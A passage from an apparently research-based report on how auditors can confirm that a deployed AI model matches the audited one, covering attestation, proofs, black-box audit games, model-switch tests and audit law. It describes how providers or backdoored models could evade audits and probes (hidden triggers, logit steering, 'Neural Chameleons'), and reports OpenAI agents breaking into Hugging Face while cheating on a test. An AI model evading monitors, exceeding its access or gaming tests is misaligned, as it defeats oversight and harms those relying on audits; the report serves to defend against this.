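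Splitting the work helps somewhat. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with a chain of hashes, so many machines can work at once. Wang projects that proving one pass through the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, would take about 14 minutes, or about 2 minutes with 12 graphics processors. Wang extrapolated these times from measurements on much narrower networks. A complete layer a third as wide as GPT-2's already needed more than the test machine's 64 gigabytes of memory.

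*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls the overhead prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights and relies on enclaves instead. *Towards Verifiable AI* trades some secrecy and certainty for speed. The provider commits to all the intermediate results, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along one path through the network, together with the weights involved. Verification takes 12.44 milliseconds. This again checks only a sample, so a provider that falsified something off the path could go undetected.

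*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) suggests a sensible division of labour: full proofs for occasional audits where nobody should have to trust hardware; sampling for heavy traffic; and enclaves where the parties trust the chip maker. An insurer could feasibly run a full proof for a disputed claim handled by a small model, but not for every sentence its chatbot writes.

### Which interval each method closes

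These methods were mostly designed for the interval between the audit and the model's use. Some also narrow the interval between the audit tool's calibration and its reading, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

| Method | Calibration-to-reading interval | Audit-to-use interval |
|---|---|---|
| Signed hash | Only if the two copies should be identical | Yes, for whoever loads the file |
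| Hardware attestation | Only if the auditor also calibrates the tool on the attested model | Yes, including for hosted models |
| Commit, then sample | Partly: can reveal changes other than the agreed training | Can reveal a switch, with a calculable probability |
| Zero-knowledge proof of answers | No | Yes, for answers with a proof |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Partly: rules out changes other than the committed training | No |

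A hash is little help in the first interval when the auditor's tool comes from the base model, because fine-tuning is supposed to change the file. An enclave could instead let the auditor calibrate a probe and take the reading in one session, on weights that nobody can alter in between. Schnabl and colleagues ran only standard benchmarks, but their protocol does not restrict what the auditor's code does. The auditor could then recalibrate on the provider's weights without seeing them, whereas a service that only answers questions does not allow recalibration at all.

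The two "partly" entries also need qualification. If there is proof that only ordinary training separates the audited model from the base model, the adversary could not have freely chosen the model's representation. The tool can still become inaccurate, because ordinary fine-tuning often makes a probe stale too. The auditor would still have to recalibrate, but only to handle accidental drift and whatever an adversary can achieve through data, not a deliberate rewrite.

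### The right model may still be a bad one

All these methods prove only that the model in use is the one that was audited. If EvilCorp builds a preference for its own drugs into the weights before anyone commits to those weights, the clinic can verify the signature, the attestation and every proof, and its patients will still get biased questions. South and colleagues make the same point about a provider that trains a model to do well on the agreed tests and then faithfully serves it. The models in *Neural Chameleons*, which evade probes when a certain cue appears, would also pass these identity checks.

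Attaching a strong proof to a bad verdict could do harm if users took the proof as evidence of quality. When an insurer reads that a model is "verified", it ought to ask whether the auditor verified the model's behaviour or only its identity.

A commitment does help the auditor in one respect, because the adversary cannot change the committed model afterwards. If the provider keeps the weights and cooperates, the auditor can return a year later and test exactly the same model with a better tool. South and colleagues propose this for concerns that emerge after release, such as a bias against a group that nobody had tested for. Schnabl and colleagues add that users can keep the signed statement for a harmful answer and show it to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. A later audit can still fail, as the theorems on undetectable backdoors show, but the adversary now has to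 hide the behaviour from future tools as well as present ones.

### Changes outside the weights

A hash of the weights also doesn't cover most of the rest of a finished product. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) distinguishes between auditing a model and auditing a deployed system. Without changing the weights, a provider can change the standing instructions or the document search, alter activations while the model runs, or adjust the probabilities of words before the software picks one.

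Suppose the clinic's model has to name one of two painkillers and gives EvilCorp's brand a probability of 20% and its rival's 80%. If the serving software adds 1.10 to the first brand's score and subtracts 0.69 from the second's, the probabilities become 60% and 40%. The weights, their hash and the activations for the patient's prompt are all the same as at the audit, so even a freshly calibrated probe that reads only the prompt would not detect the change.

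Camargo proves that this works for any set of probabilities, as long as the model gives some probability to every word that the altered system may use. Someone who sees only the answers therefore can't tell an altered system from an unaltered one with different weights. Queries may still reveal that the behaviour has changed, but not which part of the system caused it. The argument is about what is possible, and Camargo says it is not evidence that any major provider secretly steers its answers for political or commercial ends.

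The remedy is to commit to more than the weights. Camargo proposes a signed record that contains

H(weights), H(runtime policy), H(sampling settings), H(serving code), t

where H is a hash function and t is the time. The runtime policy includes any filters and steering. A fuller list adds the standing instructions and the search component. The provider would not have to publish any of these, because authorised auditors could inspect them and then compare hashes. Every change to the policy would go into a log that nobody can edit unnoticed.

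Schnabl and colleagues' protocol already covers part of this, because the chip measures the software in the enclave as well as the weights. The signed statement also includes the prompt, so a user can check whether the text that reached the model is what they typed, and detect any hidden instructions an app added on the way. But most commercial assistants add such instructions deliberately, and a user who knows they exist still can't judge whether they are harmless, so an auditor has to read them.

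Routing, where software sends each request to one of several models, is harder to cover with a single record. A provider could truthfully attest that the audited model is running on its servers while sending half the requests to another model. Only evidence attached to each answer, such as the signed statement that Schnabl and colleagues' enclave produces, shows which model a user got. Products that behave differently by region, account or price plan also need this evidence, since an auditor's test account may not get the version that patients use.

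The more parts a commitment covers, the more often it changes. Weights may stay fixed for months, but a provider might adjust a filter every week, and a searchable document collection can change hourly. Each change produces a new hash and a system that, strictly speaking, no one has audited. An auditor could approve certain kinds of change in advance, such as new documents from a named source, and require a new audit for others. Camargo also notes that attestation can establish only that the declared policy ran. Someone still has to decide whether that policy is acceptable and whether an earlier verdict still applies after an update.

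## What queries from outside can show when the provider may switch models

Hashes, enclaves and proofs all need the provider's cooperation. Suppose the insurer buys its claims decisions from a provider that keeps the model and declines to prove anything about it. An auditor can then only send questions and read the answers, and the provider can change the model as soon as the audit ends.

### The audit as a game

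*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation as a game, using a framework that Yan and Zhang proposed in 2022. The model answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the insurer should pay a claim.

1. The provider tells the auditor which class of models it uses, such as decision trees up to a certain size.
2. The auditor puts a set S of questions to the provider's model h and records the answers.
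3. The provider may then replace h with any model h′ from the same class that agrees with h on every question in S.

The provider must give the same answers on S after switching models, because otherwise the auditor could expose the switch by repeating a question. This rule suits a claims model, which always gives the same answer to the same question, better than a chatbot, whose wording is partly random.

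The auditor wants a verdict that holds for every h′ the provider could switch to. Godinot and colleagues use the gap between two groups' approval rates as their example:

μ(h) = (share of group 1 approved) − (share of group 0 approved)

The diameter, the largest possible gap μ(h′) minus the smallest, measures what the auditor still doesn't know. The gap ranges from −1 to 1, so the diameter is at most 2. If the diameter is close to 0, no permitted switch can change the gap much.

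Suppose there are ten claimants, five in each group. The auditor asks about two from each group, and the model approves one of the two in each, so the measured gap is 0. The provider can then switch to a model that gives the same four answers but approves all three remaining claimants in group 1 and none in group 0. The approval rates become 4/5 and 1/5, a gap of 0.6. The opposite switch gives −0.6, so the diameter is 1.2. Although the audit measured no gap, it rules out only gaps larger than 0.6 in either direction.

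### What a more flexible model can hide

The provider could change the gap less if its model were less flexible. Suppose the model is a lookup table that has space for three approvals and rejects everyone else. The auditor has already found two approvals, so the provider can add only one more, in either group. The gap then stays between −0.2 and 0.2, and the diameter falls from 1.2 to 0.4. With space for only two approvals, the diameter would be 0, and the same four answers would determine the gap exactly.

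Godinot and colleagues' main theorem covers the opposite extreme, a class that can produce every possible pattern of answers. If c₁ and c₀ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor asks about, then

diameter = 2 − (c₁ + c₀)

In the first version of the example, this gives 2 − (0.4 + 0.4) = 1.2. For groups of a given size, the result depends only on how many people the auditor asks about in each group, not on whom they choose or what the answers are. Drawing claimants at random within each group therefore gives the same guarantee as choosing each question in the light of earlier answers. With 300 questions for groups of 300 and 700 people, covering the whole smaller group gives a diameter of 1, while asking about 30% of each group gives 1.4. To get below 0.1 with equal coverage, the auditor has to ask about more than 95% of each group.

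Few real models can produce every pattern, but less flexible classes can also be hard to audit. For a lookup table with space for 500 of 1,000 inputs, even the best choice of 300 questions barely brings the diameter down to 1. Godinot and colleagues also extend their conclusion to models that can fit any answers on the audit set and remain accurate elsewhere, as many large models can. Their proof is weaker here because it gives only a lower bound on the diameter, and the printed bound is never above zero when the auditor samples both groups at the same rate.

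They also tried about 500 combinations of model type and settings on three datasets about people, with audits that covered 10% of the records. The diameter grew with the model's capacity, which they measured by how well it could fit random labels. On two of the datasets, it came close to 2 for the most flexible models. The most accurate settings usually had low capacity and were easy to audit, so honest providers would tend to choose auditable models anyway. A dishonest provider could choose the settings that were hardest to audit and, in most cases, lose less than 1% in accuracy.

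The study tested small models for tabular data and no language models. But a provider that hosts its own system doesn't need a flexible model to change chosen answers, because a few lines of code in front of the model can override them. The auditor then learns very little from the declared class, and the theorem about all possible patterns applies again to an auditor who doesn't know the class.

The theorem concerns guarantees against every possible switch, so an auditor with a particular suspicion can still do better than random sampling. If the insurer's customers complain that the model rejects claims for water damage, the auditor can test that complaint far better with 300 questions about water damage than with 300 about claims in general.

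### Asking again after the audit

Repeating the old questions exposes a switch by a careless provider, but a provider that has saved its old answers can return them again. Fresh questions are harder to prepare for. If a switch changes the answer for a share s of inputs, the chance that k fresh random questions include at least one affected input is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. The same formula applies to random checks on blocks of a training run.

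| Share of inputs with a changed answer | Chance that 300 fresh questions include one | Questions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 25.9% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3.0% | about 30,000 |
| one in a million | 0.03% | about 3 million |

The auditor also has to recognise a changed answer, which is hard because nobody recorded how the audited model would have answered a new question. Some changed answers are plainly wrong, but to recognise the others the auditor needs something to compare them with.

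Even an auditor who would recognise every changed answer can't reliably find rare triggers. Suppose the provider's new model pays any claim whose amount ends in a certain six digits. About one random claim in a million has that ending, so 300 random questions would almost certainly miss it, while a fraudster who knows the digits would succeed every time. Choosing questions more cleverly doesn't solve the problem in general, because Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem about queries allows for backdoors that no efficient questioner can find. An auditor who sees no changes in 300 fresh answers can say with 95% confidence that the switch affects less than about 1% of ordinary claims, but can't rule out a secret trigger.

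### Comparing two sources of answers

A provider can also cheat during the audit by answering the auditor with one model and the public with another. This is easy if regulators use a special interface for audits, because the provider then knows who is asking. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) show in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor with only this interface cannot detect manipulation that satisfies the fairness rule. They propose also collecting answers from a second source, such as the website that ordinary customers use, and looking for contradictions.

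The two sources rarely match perfectly. The audit interface might have a field for gender, while the public form asks only for a name. The auditor then has to guess the gender from the name, and wrong guesses produce mismatches even when the provider is honest. If the guess is right with probability p and the provider has altered a share γ of the compared answers, the mismatch rate is

γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

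A simple rule based on the last letter of French first names is right 94.2% of the time. If the provider is honest, 127 comparisons should therefore give about 7 mismatches. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false accusation would accuse the provider if there were more than about 12. If the provider has altered a tenth of the answers, the auditor should expect about 19.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts whether people have high incomes. The model gave women positive results 0.24 times as often as men, below the required minimum of 0.8. To appear fair on the audit interface, the simulated provider had to change 32% of women's negative results to positive. The auditor detected this 70% of the time when it used 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons, and every time when it used about 340. If 32% of all compared answers had changed, the formula would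 predict near-certain detection with 127 queries. The detection rate may have been lower partly because the provider changed only women's negative results.

The method assumes that the provider doesn't recognise the auditor on the public site, so the auditor has to look like an ordinary customer. It also assumes that the estimate of the name rule's accuracy comes from independent data. If the provider supplies that estimate, it can understate the accuracy, and the auditor will mistake its manipulation for noise. When both assumptions hold, the auditor can repeat the comparison at any time, so the method also covers the period between the audit and the model's use.

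### Knowing what a plausible model would answer

An auditor without a second source may still know the right answers to some questions. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor collects cases with known outcomes and works out how many mistakes an honest model would make on them. A provider that alters its answers to close a gap between groups will usually make more mistakes, so the auditor becomes suspicious when there are too many.

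The auditor has to keep these cases secret. If the provider knows what the auditor considers plausible, it can always find answers that look both fair and plausible. A public dataset therefore gives no protection, even if it is large and accurate. Even with secret cases, the theoretical chance of detection is zero if the known outcomes show no gap between the groups, because answers the provider has altered to look fair are still plausible.

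Even secret cases leave some room for cheating, because honest models make mistakes too. Suppose the auditor has 500 claims, 250 from each group, and tolerates 60 mistakes because honest models vary. A provider whose model makes 40 mistakes can change 20 correct answers without exceeding the limit. If all 20 are in one group, the changes close a gap of 8 percentage points. With 5,000 claims and the same error rates, the provider could change 200 answers and close the same gap, so more data doesn't solve the problem.

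The experiments are consistent with this. On employment data from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities, providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When Garcia Bourrée and colleagues enlarged the audit from 100 cases to 5,000, the gap a provider could hide shrank to zero only for the easiest task, deciding whether a person in a photograph was smiling. Insurance claims probably resemble the harder tasks, since experienced assessors may disagree about the right decision. A single audit of this kind also can't rule out a change made after the audit but before the model is used.

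### Hiding which questions count

A provider that knows the audit questions has to change very few answers. With 400 questions, 200 for each group, every changed answer moves one group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so two changes hide a gap of one point. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, make this harder by hiding which questions count:

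1. The auditor and the provider agree on a long list of cases.
2. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a commitment to its answers.
3. The auditor draws a random part of the list and retrieves only those answers, without the provider learning which ones.

The third step uses private information retrieval. The auditor sends a list of encrypted numbers, with a 1 at the position of the answer it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The provider multiplies each of its answers by the number at the same position and adds up the products, without decrypting anything. If the answers are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the auditor wants the third, the sum is 1 × 0 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. Only the auditor can decrypt the sum. Retrieving an item from a database of about one gigabyte took 0.12 seconds, so the time encryption takes is not an obstacle.

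The auditor also includes canaries, in this case questions whose honest answers are already known, for example because someone asked them through the public service beforehand. If the provider changes m of n answers, and each of k canaries goes unrecognised with probability q, the chance of catching a changed canary is

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

Godinot and colleagues used this formula to compare ordinary and oblivious audits of providers that want to hide half of the gap in their models. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection rose from 67.9% to 90.0% for a gap between racial groups in data on criminal defendants. For a gender gap in credit card data, it rose from 20.2% to 36.4%. On a hate-speech dataset where the smaller group had only 8% of the cases, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%. The method does little when groups are very unequal in size, because changing a few answers is enough to shift the smaller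 group's rate.

These calculated figures depend on how cautious the provider is. In an ordinary audit, the provider knows the questions and can change just enough answers to reach the limit. In an oblivious audit, an unlucky draw of questions could make it fail even if the gap on the full list is within the limit. The calculations therefore assume that it changes more answers than necessary, and in all seven settings the numbers match removing the whole gap instead of half. This is why the detection rate nearly doubles when detection is unlikely. A bolder provider could remove only half the gap across the list. It would then change the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, face the same risk from canaries, and pass about half the time.

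The provider also knows the full list, so it can treat cases not on the list differently, and it can still change the model after the audit despite the commitment. Godinot and colleagues would prefer a system in which the auditor sends encrypted questions of any kind and the model computes on them without decrypting them, but they consider this too slow and restrictive for now. Their current method suits decisions on a list of claims better than open conversations with a chatbot.

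### Testing whether it is still the same language model

Different answers to the same question don't show that someone has switched a language model, because the model may word its answer differently every time. The auditor has to compare whole distributions of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by sampling several answers per prompt from the provider and from a reference, which can be a copy of the model or the provider's own earlier answers. They count how many positions in two answers hold the same token and calculate

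D = (average matches within the reference sample) + (average matches within the provider's sample) − 2 × (average matches between the two samples)

For example, a reference model might answer "yes" and "no" equally often, while the provider's model answers "yes" 80% of the time. Two reference answers then match 50% of the time, two provider answers match 68% of the time, and a reference answer matches a provider answer 50% of the time. So D = 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the distributions were the same, D would be zero apart from chance variation.

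With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected compressed or watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%, with a 5% false-positive rate. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. An auditor may therefore notice a switch without knowing its purpose. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, at less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11 of them. A flag shows that the answers differ from the reference, but the cause may be compression, a faulty setting or a different model.

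The test had little power to detect a model running at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision. Because it compares answers position by position, it can also miss changes in how words combine. For example, D is zero if one model outputs "yes please" and "no thanks" equally often and another outputs "yes thanks" and "no please" equally often.

A provider can also mix models, sending only some requests to a substitute. If the substitute gets a share s of the requests, the difference between the two distributions shrinks to s times its full size. D is a squared distance, so it shrinks to s² times its full size. When 20% of requests go to the substitute, D is only 4% of its full size. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect for two Llama models of 70 billion weights, each mixed with compressed versions of itself. When the compressed version got 20% of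 requests, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest provider. For smaller models, the test detected a compressed version less than 20% of the time, even when it had completely replaced the original.

Other tests did no better against compression. Earlier researchers had used classifiers to tell different models apart by style with about 98% accuracy, but the same classifiers scored between 49% and 52% when Cai and colleagues had them distinguish a model from its compressed version. Standard benchmark scores were also too similar to help. Asking the model for its name is useless against a dishonest provider, which can instruct it to give a different one. The probabilities that a model assigns to its own words are more revealing, but four of the eleven providers in the study did not disclose them in March 2025. An auditor also cannot demand identical output, because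 over 100 prompts with randomness switched off, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from Cai and colleagues' own copies of the models.

An honest provider may therefore look dishonest if the auditor's reference runs on different software or hardware. To avoid this, *API-TAIL* (October 2026) tests against a range of legitimate ways to serve the model instead of a single reference. None of the 26 ordinary honest services in its trials exceeded the permitted rate of false alarms. When a provider substituted another model in 10% of requests, the test detected it with a few hundred queries, which cost a few cents and took a few minutes of computing on the auditor's own graphics processor. At least for the two model families in the study, a provider can no longer cheat safely by mixing models at the rates that defeated the earlier test.

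*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) estimates the share of requests that a substitute model answers. Its tests cover 16 models from ten families. Such an estimate would help an insurer tell an occasional fallback during busy hours from a systematic replacement.

Ristea and Mavroudis describe LLMmap, an identity test that distinguishes 42 versions of language models with over 95% accuracy from eight specially written prompts. They point out that such tests look for a swap between different models, whereas a provider may alter a system that it still regards as the same model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses this case with a method that checks whether a model has changed since the first measurement, through fine-tuning, compression or new standing instructions. The method is cheap enough to repeat often, so an auditor who has just finished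 an audit can use it to learn when the model needs another look, although a detected change doesn't mean that the model has become worse.

Passing an identity test proves less than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of well-known models. It warns that a pass doesn't certify faithful service, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. A provider that recognises those prompts can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The auditor can reduce this risk by using ordinary accounts to send new prompts that resemble ordinary use, but a switch that affects one request in a million would still go undetected.

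Cai and colleagues conclude that no method based on software alone can reliably expose a provider determined to hide a model switch, and they recommend hardware attestation. The slowdown from attestation may be less of an obstacle than it appeared from Schnabl and colleagues' prototype. When Cai and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion weights on an H100 graphics processor, with 64 requests at a time, using an enclave reduced the number of tokens produced per second by less than 3%.

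## Who holds the model in practice between audit and use

Whether the disadvantage that Merrill and Medley describe arises in practice depends on who can change a model between the tool's calibration and its reading of the model, or between the verdict and the model's use. It is fairly clear who has that access for the common ways of supplying a model, but much harder to say how often anyone misuses it, because nobody seems to track this.

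### Downloads, hosted models and middlemen

Anyone who downloads open weights has a copy that no outsider can change afterwards. The downloader then controls the model between audit and use, and a signed hash is enough to confirm that the file hasn't changed. The interval between calibrating the audit tool and using it to read the model is less secure. If the tool was calibrated on the base model, whoever uploaded the fine-tune had access during this interval, and an intruder who got into that person's account or the hosting site may have had it too. Most uploaders presumably have no interest in deceiving an auditor.

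A developer that serves its own model can change the weights between the tool's calibration and the audit, or between the audit and use. An outside auditor has little protection against this unless the developer agrees to attestation or lets inspectors in.

A third-party host also has access to the model, and may run a compressed or altered copy even if the auditor examined the developer's published weights. Gao and colleagues flagged 11 of 31 Llama services, which is the closest figure to a rate for this, though a flag doesn't necessarily mean that anybody cheated. A firm that fine-tunes a model, as EvilCorp does, has access in the first interval, and in both intervals if it also hosts the model.

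### Malicious files in model repositories

In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face that could run code on the computer that loaded them. This kind of attack targets the user's machine and may leave the model's answers unchanged.

Changing a model's answers is also feasible. In 2023 Mithril Security, a French start-up, uploaded an altered copy of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to Hugging Face. The account name differed from EleutherAI's by one letter. The copy gave a false answer about the first moon landing but scored almost the same as the original on a standard test. Mithril Security did this as a public warning.

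In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An intruder with write access to such a site might alter model files that many people download. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls the economic damage minimal, and no altered model files seem to have come to light.

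None of these cases involved an audited model. Apart from researchers' experiments, there also seems to be no public case of anyone trying to mislead an auditor by altering a model after the audit tool was calibrated. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Introspection adapters date from April 2026, so there has been little time for anyone to benefit from defeating one, and the only visible result of a successful attempt would be a clean audit report.

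### The Maverick that nobody could download

The best-documented mismatch between a tested and a released model involved no tampering. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick with open weights. Meta had entered a separate variant, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", on LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that in them, the variant consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Meta said it had optimised the variant for conversation. LMArena then tested the publicly downloadable version. According to AI News, several older models outperformed it, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

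LMArena could conclude from the original votes that people liked the experimental variant's answers. But those votes weren't reliable evidence about the downloadable model, even though the two shared most of their name, so ranking that model required a new test.

It is well established that Meta disclosed too little, but the evidence that it meant to mislead anyone is mixed. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not forbid customised versions and that Meta had correctly labelled this one as experimental. But readers had no notice that the results did not apply to the model they could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the variant to please human voters. Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reports that a Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated Llama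 4 to get higher scores.

Meta had both the experimental version of Maverick that LMArena tested and the public version at the same time, so nobody had to alter a model between the test and the release. Inspecting either version for tampering would have found nothing wrong, and recalibrating a probe on the experimental version would have produced an accurate reading of a model that Meta didn't release to the public. A published hash of the tested weights would have let anyone who downloaded Maverick detect the mismatch. LMArena responded by changing its policies and testing the public version.

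### Early checkpoints and missing safeguards

A tester may also have good reasons to examine a different version. Outside testers often used to get the final checkpoint, the last copy of the weights saved during training, shortly before release. This suits an audit of the finished product because those weights are about as close as possible to the released ones. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that access at that stage comes too late for other purposes. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, says that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development and that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught it. A developer may also use a model internally long before releasing it.

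A tester who audits an earlier checkpoint learns about the model that the developer's staff are using now, but further training may add, remove or hide behaviour before release. If the checkpoint deceives its users, the tester has good reason to look for the same behaviour in the released model, though the released model may deceive users even if the checkpoint doesn't. A probe calibrated on the checkpoint may also no longer be accurate on the released model.

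Safeguards are another source of differences. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that if a model turns out to be very capable at hacking or biology, its developer may make it decline certain tasks for the general public. A tester who wants to know the limits of the model's abilities needs a copy without such safeguards.

Suppose the unprotected copy completes a simulated attack in 30 of 100 attempts. If the released system blocks 95% of attempts, regardless of whether they would have worked, members of the public will succeed in about 1.5 of 100. The tester hasn't measured that blocking rate. A determined tester's failure to get the unprotected copy to complete the attack is stronger evidence about the released system, because adding a filter won't make the model more capable, although further training might.

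These are ordinary engineering differences, and they are misleading only if someone presents the result as applying to the public version. Even with an accurate label, the test still differs from real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings tested.

### What European law requires after a change

Laws and voluntary pledges differ in what they have someone examine and in what leads to a new examination.

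| Rule or pledge | What the examination covers | What leads to a new one | Who holds the weights meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | A model, including its provider's later training | A continuing duty on the provider | The provider, and anyone with a copy if it is open |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A system | A substantial modification | Whoever runs the system |
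| Illinois SB 315 | A company's compliance | A year passing | The developer |
| Embedded evaluators, as pledged | A company's practices and models | Nothing, because access is continuous | The developer |
| OpenAI's first embedded assessments | Selected models, tests and training records | A further agreement | OpenAI |

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, but the Act does not require an outside auditor. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, further training by the same provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and its duties then cover only the modification.

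Few fine-tunes come close to that threshold. For a given model, the computing power needed for full training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens processed. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, another firm would need about 5 trillion to reach a third of the original computing power. A fine-tune on 10 million tokens uses less than a millionth. EvilCorp would stay far below the threshold, and an edit to the weights that involved no training would not count towards it at all. The threshold determines who has legal duties, but a change far below it can still make an audit tool fail.

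The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, cover changes more directly. Once these rules apply, the provider will have to repeat the system's conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Because the assessment covers the whole system, adding a filter or document search could count, as could changing the weights. In many cases, though, the provider is allowed to do the assessment itself.

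### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 7 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, and begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

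The auditor mainly checks whether the company complies with the Act's requirements for a published safety framework. The report must cover compliance and any material deviations, the company's internal controls, the audit method and conflicts of interest. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other and that payment can't depend on the result. An auditor might test a model to check whether the company follows its framework, but a finding of compliance would not certify that model.

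The audit is annual, even if the developer releases new models in between. For each new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must instead publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that this report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and states how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that replaced its main model every two months would release about six models between audits. If it changed a model the day after an audit, a year could pass before an auditor returned.

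The Illinois law does address custody. A developer's framework must cover how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, so the auditor has reason to examine who can write to the file. This covers intruders and employees who exceed their authority, but not changes that the developer authorises or any changes to released weights. The penalties are also modest, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that earns just over $500 million, those are about 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue.

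### Evaluators inside the developer

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that outside evaluators have "ongoing, employee-like access" at every frontier developer, and he immediately committed Anthropic to this. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators at Anthropic would get desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk teams. They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said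 his company would also give evaluators employee-like access.

If evaluators worked beside the training team, the developer would still hold the weights but could not easily change them unobserved. The evaluators could recalibrate a probe after every update and check which weights file was deployed. Nobody would have to define how large a change must be to justify a new audit. The evaluators would also see internal models that are never released, which pre-release tests don't cover.

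The arrangements in place by November 2026 are narrower. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developer's controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs during internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

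Apollo Research's earlier *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that embedded evaluators should confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer. An audit of specific claims has a more precise scope than an audit of a whole company. For example, new training would reopen the question of whether training encouraged subversion. An update to a document search would not change that result, though it might affect what the model does during internal use.

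METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They give METR samples from the run's checkpoints and records from training, testing and monitoring. METR can use these to follow how behaviour changed between checkpoints, though it depends on OpenAI to supply the right ones. Its conclusions will concern that run, so a model that OpenAI trains further before release would need another evaluation.

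Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the lab will have access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, but that it may publish results only about released ones. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it can ask OpenAI for more during the pilot and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

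Goodfire's work comes closest to auditing with probes, since its researchers will analyse the internals of models during training. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. This may make the models better, but if OpenAI trained them to produce favourable readings, a later audit would need a different tool.

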